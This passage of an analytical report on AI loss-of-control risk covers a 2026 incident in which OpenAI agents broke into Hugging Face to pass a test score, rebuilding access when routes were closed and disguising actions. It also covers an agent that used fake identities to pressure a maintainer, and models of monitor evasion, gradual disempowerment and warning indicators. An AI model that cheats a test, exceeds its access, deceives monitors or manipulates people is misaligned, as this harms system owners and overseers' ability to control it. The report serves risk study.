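People also still controlled the systems that mattered. Hugging Face could cancel credentials and rebuild servers, and OpenAI could switch off its models because it hosted them itself. Switching them off still took time. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down every job using that family of models, but they then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

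The agents mostly didn't resist the final lockout. When their credentials stopped working, some waited for the service to come back, and one told the others that the route no longer worked. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how they had earlier rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. A system that aimed to keep control would have had reason to prepare for the lockout too.

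The agents could have done much more harm with the same access. They got as far as proposing a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the proposal was closed without taking effect. Many organisations build on models and software from Hugging Face, so if a harmful change had gone out to users, the failure could have spread to thousands of other companies, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did.

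The political consequences could also have been worse. Schneier predicts that the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The technical damage would have been the same, but governments might have mistaken the incident for a deliberate attack.

### What tests and company reports leave out

OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It has since found in tests that running a model with the instructions and tools of OpenAI's commercial products can reduce the rate of attempts to compromise systems outside the model's task by a factor of more than 100.

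That would be a large improvement, but it might not be enough for a company that runs huge numbers of agents. Suppose 20,000 agents each independently have a 3.5% chance of joining an attack. On average, 700 would join. If the chance falls to a hundredth of that, the average falls to seven, and the probability that none joins is about one in 1,100. But the real agents didn't act independently. Most joined after others had made progress, so a much lower rate might have stopped the group from forming at all.

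The test also made cheating more likely than it would be in ordinary use. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI let agents work on them for far longer than its customers can. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies involved. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions for the outside investigation, and it could remove confidential information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But their agreement didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of those relies on OpenAI's own statements.

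They also had only six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

Any list of known incidents also underestimates detection lags, because it leaves out failures that nobody has detected. If agents broke into a company in April and nobody has noticed yet, that case is missing from the table, and its lag is already longer than any listed there.

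The effect on severity is harder to judge. Companies have little reason to publicise small incidents that stay inside their laboratories, so many may go unreported. A failure that did enormous damage would be hard to hide, unless the damage was slow to appear.

### Would more capable agents do more harm?

Dario Amodei and Ajeya Cotra both infer from the attack on Hugging Face that similar behaviour by more capable AI systems could be catastrophic. Nobody told the agents to attack. They did it for the sake of a test score, even though they recognised that it was wrong. On this view, the harm was limited mainly by the agents' capabilities, and AI capabilities are growing quickly. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he warns about a swarm that could seize the internet within six to twelve months.

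One sceptical reply is that the attack owed more to ordinary security mistakes than to AI. noze points to a shared account with far too much access and to keys stored where an intruder could read them. Companies already know how to fix such mistakes, but the mistakes are common, and a large group of agents can look for all of them at once. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

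OpenAI gives a different reason to be cautious about the inference. It calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. But versions of that combination had appeared several times at OpenAI between May and July, so it can't have been very rare there. It may well be rare among ordinary users, who give agents fewer impossible tasks and usually run far fewer agents.

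Greater capability would not necessarily have made this attack worse. A more capable agent might have worked out that nobody was checking its transcript, submitted the answer it already had and left Hugging Face alone. It would still have cheated, but harmlessly. Greater capability makes an agent more dangerous when its goal requires access to other people's systems.

The inference is therefore stronger for large accidents than for a takeover. An agent pursuing a passing score needs nothing more once it has one, whereas a takeover requires a goal that people would continue to obstruct. The published evidence does not show that these agents had such a goal. They did try to deceive whatever could keep them from passing. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully disguised actions, all of them apparently small trials. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool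 human reviewers, but the agents expected a machine to score them. If they had expected a person to check their work, they would have had the same reason to deceive that person.

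## How can a failure build up for years before anyone sees harm?

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack almost hour by hour because the agents left logs. A slower failure might leave no such record. AI could gradually take over work, decisions and public debate through steps that were all legal and mostly popular. Two papers explain how that could still end in catastrophe.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

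Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds as smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience, until some trigger sets off the collapse.

Her example of the accumulative route is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust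 any source of information can't work together to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The blackouts in Kasirzadeh's story happen suddenly, but they follow more than ten years of build-up, which began when companies rapidly adopted AI without managing the risks in the late 2020s. One way to tell the two kinds of risk apart is to ask whether the society of 2025 would have recovered from the same attack. If so, better protection for the grids would remove only one possible trigger, and a pandemic or a financial crisis might have the same effect later. The pattern resembles Part II of *What failure looks like*, but Kasirzadeh's story doesn't require AI systems that seek influence.

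Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

### Gradual disempowerment

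Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that needs neither a trigger nor a hostile AI system. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. They think the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen an economy or a state that could do without human work.

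In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to serve them. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would also be slower than its competitors. The change could begin before AI could do a job, because students and employers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace. The resulting shortage of skilled people would give employers another reason to automate.

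Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. They could also test new versions faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example that began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

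States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The same might happen to a government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. An automated security force might do neither, and it could help a government prevent protests.

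Kulveit and colleagues argue that one of these systems may not be able to correct the others. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the state for their money just as the state stopped depending on them for its own. If the state regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain more control over what they saw and read. Meanwhile, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, which would help them grow and give them more to spend, and all of this could happen without anyone planning it.

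The same connections could also keep people in power, because people start with the votes, the property and the armies, and could use each to protect the others. Kulveit and colleagues show that influence can flow in a harmful direction, but they don't measure how strong it is in either direction.

They also give no timetable, though they quote one from Critch. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. "Gradual" in this debate can therefore mean ten or twenty years.

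AI companies' safety tests are unlikely to detect this kind of gradual failure. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and lists only the sudden kind among the risks that leading companies typically assess. Testing a single model can show what the model can do, but not how much a society has come to rely on it.

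### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

Most of this is hard to test, but researchers can measure whether people get worse at a task once AI helps them with it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths while AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

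The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed with the season. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The figures show how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

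| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's change from the first phase to the last was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. But their trial can't rule out a modest lasting loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors' final rate extends down to about 23%.

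Two other studies are more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that doctors' unassisted detection held steady over three years, although Pedersen and colleagues caution that practice over such a long period could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results later, but they studied only six doctors.

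The larger worry is that a society could stop training new people in a skill, as the invented ambulance service did, and lose the skill without any individual getting worse at it. A study that followed the same people for a few years would not detect this loss, even if it gave a clear answer about individual doctors.

### How slow change can end in a sudden break

A slow loss of control could stay slow to the end, or it could reach a tipping point, where a small further change has a very large effect. A simple equation shows how a tipping point can arise:

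dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of human control, which is high when people can steer the systems they depend on, and a is outside support for that control, such as training, laws and public demand for human decisions. The x term makes control self-reinforcing, because people with power can use it to keep power, while people without it struggle to get it back. The x³ term stops x from growing without limit. The equation is illustrative and has not been fitted to data.

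The system balances where the right-hand side is zero. When a is 0, it can settle at x = 1, with people in control, or at x = −1, with control lost. It also balances at x = 0, but that point is unstable, like a ball on top of a hill. As a falls, the high state and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet when a is about −0.385, at x = 0.58, where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is zero. If a falls any further, the high state no longer exists, and x falls to the low one.

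| Outside support, a | High state, x | Sudden loss of x that would tip the system | Recovery time after a small shock, compared with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 1.5 times |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 2.3 times |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 10.5 times |
| −0.39 | None | None needed | No recovery |

As support falls from 0 to −0.38, x declines by only about a third. A further fall of 0.01 eventually takes it to −1.16.

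After the collapse, the low state persists until support, a, rises above +0.385. Raising it back to −0.38 would not be enough, so recovery takes far more support than prevention would have. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. The ambulance service might have kept its skills by training one dispatcher a year, but once the last experienced dispatcher had left, it would have needed a whole new crew and outsiders to teach them.

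Kasirzadeh's trigger is like a shock in this model. When a is −0.30, support is still above the threshold, but a sudden loss of 0.5 tips the system anyway. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, support could fall below the threshold without any crisis.

Collapse can be slow after a system crosses a tipping point. If support drops only to −0.39, x takes about 25 units of time to fall from 0.63 to zero, compared with about three units if support drops to −0.5. The equation doesn't set the length of a unit, which could be a month or a decade. After a narrow crossing, people might still have time to restore support, if they knew they had crossed the tipping point.

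The result depends on the assumption that control is self-reinforcing. If the equation were dx/dt = a − x, control would decline in step with support and recover just as easily. Nobody knows which equation better describes human control over AI, and the colonoscopy studies can't settle the question.

### Warning signals

Scheffer and colleagues (2009), whose work on thresholds Kasirzadeh cites, described signs that a system such as a lake or the climate may be close to a tipping point. The main sign is slower recovery from small shocks, as in the last column of the table. Researchers often can't observe recovery directly, so they look for indirect evidence in a series of measurements. As recovery slows, each value becomes more like the one before it, and the values vary more.

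If we add small random shocks to the equation, lowering a from 0 to −0.38 raises the correlation between readings one unit of time apart from 0.14 to 0.83 and roughly triples the typical size of the swings.

But the swings would also triple if support stayed at 0 and the shocks became three times as large, perhaps during a run of wars and recessions. Anyone relying on the swings would then raise a false alarm. Larger shocks would not raise the correlation, but longer-lasting ones would.

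The signals can also fail to reveal a danger. When a is −0.30, a moderate shock can tip the system, but the correlation is only 0.43. With 20 readings, the standard error is about 0.2, so an observer could easily mistake 0.43 for the safe value of 0.14. If support collapsed quickly, the observer wouldn't have time to collect even 20 readings. Under the second equation, control could decline to nothing without producing either signal, because that system has no tipping point.

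There is also no agreed way to measure x. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Kasirzadeh leaves open which early-warning signals to use. Some obvious measures, such as wages, could mislead people. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before AI can do every task.

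### Would people notice and reverse course?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that slowness is a protection. An AI takeover may not be apparent until it is too late to respond, whereas a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem as it develops. They can also use powerful AI to help them, as long as it isn't severely misaligned.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might notice the problem, but doubt that noticing would be enough. As in Christiano's stories, a country that limited AI could fall behind, and the strongest economies might then be those whose people had the least power. The researchers expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and think lasting success would require international coordination.

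Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He says they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, even though history is full of conflict over new technologies. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries. She also mentions citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account this only leads governments to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but mainly to explain how AI would weaken them. Jedlička is right that neither paper estimates how strong the opposition would be.

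The decline of the English monarchy offers some support to each side. Kings lost almost all their power over several centuries but kept their title and palaces, so formal authority can outlast real control. But the process was not quiet, since Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove another out of the country.

Opposition could also make the outcome more sudden. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI before the technology arrives. He compares this kind of effect to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A conflict over AI might stop the drift towards disempowerment, but it might also be the shock that makes a weakened society collapse.

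### Would aligned AI warn people?

An AI that follows people's preferences won't give them wisdom they don't want, according to one commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Someone who would rather not question a cherished belief or disturb a comfortable arrangement may get an assistant that respects that wish. The commenter is replying to the argument that if AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where society was heading and how to change course.

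Kulveit and colleagues add that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. Suppose there are 100 companies. Automating earns a company 5 units of profit but costs every company, including itself, 0.1 units, because the workers it dismisses buy less. An honest AI adviser would tell each company to automate, since doing so brings it a net gain of 4.9. If all 100 do so, each earns 5 but loses 10, leaving it 5 units worse off.

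The adviser could warn every company about this, but the warning alone wouldn't change what was best for each of them. They would need a binding agreement. AI might make such agreements much easier to negotiate and enforce, in which case the objection would be strong.

### Does disempowerment have to be catastrophic?

Handing decisions to AI could be an improvement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI might handle complex problems better and so increase people's effective control. The essay's rough guess is that the risks Kulveit and colleagues describe are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

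Some critics on LessWrong also expect power to end up with a few people, not with AI. They argue that shareholders today often know little about what their companies are doing but still receive the profits, and that if AI-run companies were starving the public, a politician could win votes by promising to stop them. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if these safeguards didn't fail completely, and expected the first weak point to be the question of legal rights for AI systems.

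Another participant put the chance of gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power at about 40%. That figure is hard to compare with the essay's guess because the essay treats the two as separate risks.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are today but have a shrinking share of influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools and wider audiences but remain marginal within modern states. They would still consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose how to use its resources. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to meet their basic needs even as the economy grows. Past tyrannies needed human workers and soldiers, which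 somewhat limited how badly they could treat people. A fully automated state would have no such limit, so Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least certain part of the argument. If the economy grew 1,000-fold while people's share of it fell to 1%, they would be ten times as rich. They could live comfortably on that if everything they needed became more plentiful as the economy grew. But the supply of land is nearly fixed, and with present farming methods people couldn't feed themselves on 1% of today's farmland. They might see food prices rise for years and understand exactly why, but by then they could have too little power to do anything about it.

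## Can people notice and respond in time?

A failure is abrupt when H < D + R, so slow detection or a slow response can make it abrupt even if the AI systems do nothing unusual. How much this matters depends on how fast the failure grows while people work out what to do.

### What a delay costs

If a failure grows by doubling, its size when people contain it is

starting size × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

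The delay, D + R, is the time from onset to containment. Suppose agents have broken into one company's network and are spreading to others. The table shows how many companies they would reach for each one they started with.

| Doubling time | After one day | After two days | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 16 | 256 | 268 million |
| One day | 2 | 4 | 128 |
| One month | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.18 |

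Responding in one day instead of two prevents 94% of the damage if the damage doubles every six hours, half if it doubles every day, and very little if it doubles every month.

No failure could reach 268 million companies this way, because growth slows as the targets run out. If only 100 companies were vulnerable and growth followed the usual S-shaped curve, a six-hour doubling time would bring the total to about 14 after one day, 72 after two and nearly 100 after four. Cutting the response delay from two days to one would then save about 58 companies, but cutting it from eight days to four would save almost none, because nearly all of them would already have been affected by day four. An organisation that responds very slowly could therefore shorten its delay a lot and see almost no benefit until the delay fell below H.

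AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to stopping a car. Even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to press them. The page also gives the main counterargument, that AI will probably speed up detection and response as well as the dangers. Hugging Face, for example, used its own AI to detect and analyse the break-in of July 2026.

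If AI made a failure and the whole response to it ten times faster, the failure would double the same number of times before the response was complete, but part of the response depends on people. Suppose a failure doubles in size every six hours, and the response takes 36 hours of technical analysis plus 12 hours for managers and officials to decide what to do. The failure would double eight times in those 48 hours, growing to 256 times its original size if nothing limited it. Now suppose AI makes the failure and the analysis ten times faster, but the decisions still take 12 hours. The response would take 15.6 hours and the failure would double every 36 minutes, so it would double 26 times and grow to about 67 million times its original size. Faster analysis helps a great deal only if people can also make their decisions faster or in advance.

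### A model of the race between oversight and evasion

Using AI to watch other AI raises the problem of whether the watching AI can be trusted. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a mathematical model of this problem in 2026. In the model, AI labour that goes into building more AI is either cooperative, meaning it helps people oversee and correct future systems, or uncooperative, meaning it makes those systems harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. The model counts tasks rather than systems, so a single AI system can do both kinds.

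The central equation describes how the uncooperative share of AI labour, u, changes:

du/dσ = γ × (U/F − u)

U = (1 − f) × (k₁c + k₂h + k₃u)

U is the new uncooperative labour and F is all the new labour that people and AI are currently building, so U/F is the uncooperative share of new labour. If U/F is higher than the overall uncooperative share, u, then u rises. The variable σ measures time by growth in AI labour instead of by the calendar, and increases by one each time AI labour grows about 2.7-fold.

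| Term | Meaning | Central value today |
|---|---|---|
| u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% |
| c | Cooperative share of AI labour | 95% |
| h | Human labour for each unit of AI labour | 5 |
| k₁ | Leakage from cooperative AI: how much of its work accidentally produces uncooperative AI | 6.2% |
| k₂ | Leakage from human developers | 6.2% |
| k₃ | How well uncooperative labour reproduces, compared with cooperative labour | 1 |
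| f | Share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed | 28% |
| γ | How quickly new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |

With these values, human leakage contributes 0.31 to the bracket in the second equation, leakage from cooperative AI 0.06, and reproduction 0.05. Fixes remove 28% of the total, leaving U at 0.30. F is about 5.9, so 5.1% of new labour is uncooperative, and the existing share of 5% barely changes.

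U/F doesn't stay at that level, because AI labour grows while human labour is fixed. If human labour were negligible and nothing else had changed, U/F would be 8.0%. Existing uncooperative AI would do more of the work of building the next generation, so its share would start to rise. EleutherAI therefore predicts that misbehaviour will trend upwards as AI takes over AI development, unless people work harder to prevent it.

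The share that gets fixed, f, also changes. Monitoring has to detect a problem before developers can repair it. New kinds of automation can fail in new ways that monitors don't cover, and uncooperative AI develops ways to evade the monitors. The central estimate is that a unit of uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. As u rises, monitors miss more, so f falls and u rises further.

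In the central run, u settles at about 25%. Most of the rise comes from leakage and reproduction, but evasion adds considerably to it. If f stayed at 28%, the same equation would give a final share of about 16%.

EleutherAI treats any uncooperative share of AI labour above 10% as high-risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. The model also becomes less reliable above 10%, because its equations leave out the possibility that a large uncooperative workforce might attack the cooperative one. A share of 25% is therefore better understood as a policy failure than as a prediction that a quarter of AI labour would behave badly forever.

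### How long the failures take

The group also ran the model hundreds of times with random inputs. In 35% of the runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10%. The table shows the runs that ended above 20%, with the central run for comparison. Parity is when AI labour contributes as much to building AI as human labour does. At the central growth rate, it is about a year away.

| Run | When the uncooperative share passes 20% |
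|---|---|
| Fastest tenth of failing runs | By around parity |
| Fastest quarter | Within about 5 months after parity |
| Median failing run | About 1.4 years after parity |
| Slowest quarter | More than 3 years after parity |
| Central run | More than 5 years after parity |

These dates assume that AI labour doubles every five months. With a different doubling time, the model gives the same sequence of events, only faster or slower. The median failing run passes 20% a little over three doublings after parity, which would be about ten months if a doubling took three months and nearly two years if it took seven.

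Human institutions don't speed up as AI labour grows. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law. In that time, AI labour grows 28-fold if it doubles every five months, and 256-fold if it doubles every three. A failure that takes more than a year could therefore still be too fast for the legislature to respond to.

The model assumes that nobody changes policy, so its dates estimate how much time people would have to respond, not what would happen if they did.

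### What if the change is sudden?

Failure is smooth in these runs because leakage and most of the other inputs stay constant within each run. EleutherAI acknowledges that failure would be abrupt if leakage jumped. Leakage could jump if a new generation of AI systems had very different goals from the last, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. EleutherAI represents Agent-4 with a leakage rate of 90%.

If leakage from cooperative AI jumps to 90% when the uncooperative share reaches 10% in the central run, more than half of all AI labour becomes uncooperative within one doubling, or about five months. By contrast, the rise from 5% to 10% takes more than two years. A real jump could be faster, because the model replaces old systems gradually, while a company can move all its work to a new system in a day.

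A sudden failure should be easier to notice, though. Uncooperative AI needs time to develop new ways of evading monitors, so existing monitors keep working for a while. If they catch 30% of misbehaviour and the true rate rises from 10% to 50%, the observed rate rises from 3% to 15%. If the true rate rises gradually, the AI has time to get better at evading the monitors, and the observed rate may hardly change. A sudden failure therefore leaves less time to respond, but people will probably notice it sooner. This would not apply to a system that could already evade the monitors when it was deployed, perhaps because it had planned its behaviour beforehand.

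Reversing a jump would also take much more effort. In the central run, either doing about three times as much monitoring or fixing known problems about six times as fast would keep the uncooperative share below 10%. With leakage at 90%, monitoring and repair would both have to become about 30 times as productive to hold the share just above 10%.

Smaller, temporary changes matter too. A newly discovered way for uncooperative AI to spread could do permanent damage even if it works for only a few months, whereas a few unusually safe months add little lasting protection. When leakage and reproduction fluctuated over time, the share of runs that ended well fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the fluctuations.

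### How much depends on guesses?

The most important inputs are also among the least certain. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their central values.

| Change | Final uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Cooperative AI leaks half as much | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative AI reproduces a little over 30% less well | Just under 10% |
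| Uncooperative AI reproduces 10% better | 100% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

The 100% figure comes from solving the published equations, and the others are EleutherAI's own results. A small change in how well uncooperative AI reproduces would turn the central run into a complete takeover of AI development, and nobody has measured this quantity. The central value of 1, which gives neither kind of labour an advantage, is a reasonable starting assumption but not evidence.

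The estimate of leakage depends on other estimates. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6% to 4.8% of its models' ordinary use, depending on the model. Google DeepMind's tests found sabotage in 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in only a fraction of a percent of more realistic tasks. EleutherAI settled on 2.5% as the observed rate and assumed that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, which gives the 5% in the model. The assumed catch rate is especially uncertain, since monitors in experiments caught between about 30% and 90% of hidden misbehaviour, depending on what they could see.

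The model also counts all of that misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although most misbehaviour today probably isn't. For example, a coding agent that lies about finishing a task doesn't necessarily make the next AI model more likely to lie. EleutherAI expects self-reproducing misbehaviour to become more common, and the assumption is meant to represent that increase. If the increase doesn't happen, the problem nearly disappears.

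Another input, EleutherAI's assumption that AI makes AI developers only about 20% faster, may be too low. It puts parity more than two doublings away. If overall AI progress had sped up by the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in METR's survey, parity would be at most seven months away and might already have arrived, though such self-reports are probably too high.

The 35% of runs that ended well depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose for the random inputs, so it shouldn't be read as a 35% chance of success. The range for reproduction ran from 0.85 to 1.35, so half of the runs gave uncooperative AI an advantage of at least 10%, which is enough to cause a takeover when the other inputs are at their central values. This helps explain why the median failing run is so much faster than the central one. A range centred on 1 would probably have produced more good outcomes, and no data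 rule it out.

The model is more useful for showing which measurements would matter, and one of them is already partly available. EleutherAI found that when Anthropic retested the same AI models with newer methods, the tests tended to find more misbehaviour. The model predicts this, since better monitoring should catch what older monitoring missed. If repeated tests of an old AI model eventually stopped finding anything new, researchers could estimate how much misbehaviour the original tests had missed.

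But that estimate would arrive late, perhaps several model generations after the model it described. EleutherAI suggests that companies could use older, better-understood systems to develop new AI. This would slow development somewhat and leave more time for testing.

### Can people tell which way things are going?

In the model, observed misbehaviour is a useful but imperfect warning. The chance that the run ends well rises from 35% to 60% if the observed rate at parity is no higher than today's, and falls to 29% if it is higher. The same comparison is more informative when AI labour has reached five times human labour. The chance is then 79% if the rate is no higher than today's and 22% if it is higher.

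For these figures to average out to 35%, only about a fifth of the runs can have the reassuring result, an observed rate of misbehaviour at or below today's when they reach parity. Most runs, including many that end well, would show some increase in misbehaviour, so people would have to decide how to respond to an ambiguous warning.

EleutherAI concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety". For every run in its sample that ended well, another ended badly even though its observed misbehaviour rate stayed within two percentage points of the first run's. Two points is a wide margin when today's observed rate is only 2.5%, so more precise measurements might tell some of these paired runs apart. But real measurements are probably not that precise, and changing the test or the model that scores it can also change the result.

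Evidence of danger can be much more conclusive than evidence of safety. If the monitors weren't raising false alarms, an observed rate of 20% would prove that the true rate was above the 10% line. By parity, about a third of the runs already differed by more than a percentage point from every run that ended well. A warning system built on such a model could therefore identify some dangerous paths with confidence, but it could never confirm that a path was safe.

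### Warning signs outside the model

Governments could watch for particular kinds of behaviour instead of a single rate. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. They distinguish an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it has happened. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and propose seven indicators:

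- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to follow the right ones.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** getting access, money or tools that nobody approved.
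- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training.
- **Drift:** gradually becoming less safe during use.

The authors combine these into a scale of severity:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
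| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real incidents, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people time to move through the levels. But they warn that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at the most serious levels people may not have enough time to contain a problem after detecting it. If the failure is fast, people therefore have to make the useful decisions at Level 2 or 3, when the evidence is still disputed.

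The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2 on the scale. They include the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three breaches and an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that incident, an agent in a cyber test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created false online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognised what was happening and rejected the code.

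The Level 2 rating is debatable. The Institute for Security and Technology found three indicators in the open-source case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition. Two in the same system can be enough for Level 3, and three in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. The published scale doesn't make clear whether one Level 4 criterion is enough, or whether the harm and the widespread incidents are also required. The lower rating may be sensible, since the attempt failed and nobody reported any harm. But if a level is meant to trigger an emergency response, people need to agree beforehand on how to assign it, because arguing over the rating during an emergency would delay the response.

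All seven indicators also concern how AI systems behave, so the scale could stay at Level 0 throughout a gradual disempowerment by obedient systems.

Even good indicators help only if someone is checking them. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and announced them nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that none of the summer's incidents took place under real-time monitoring. One company's disclosure can therefore help others find failures they missed, but only after those failures have happened.

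### What happens after the alarm

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies had not agreed on how to escalate a warning, and governments relied mostly on those companies to detect incidents. The study recommends shared criteria, mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection and regular exercises.

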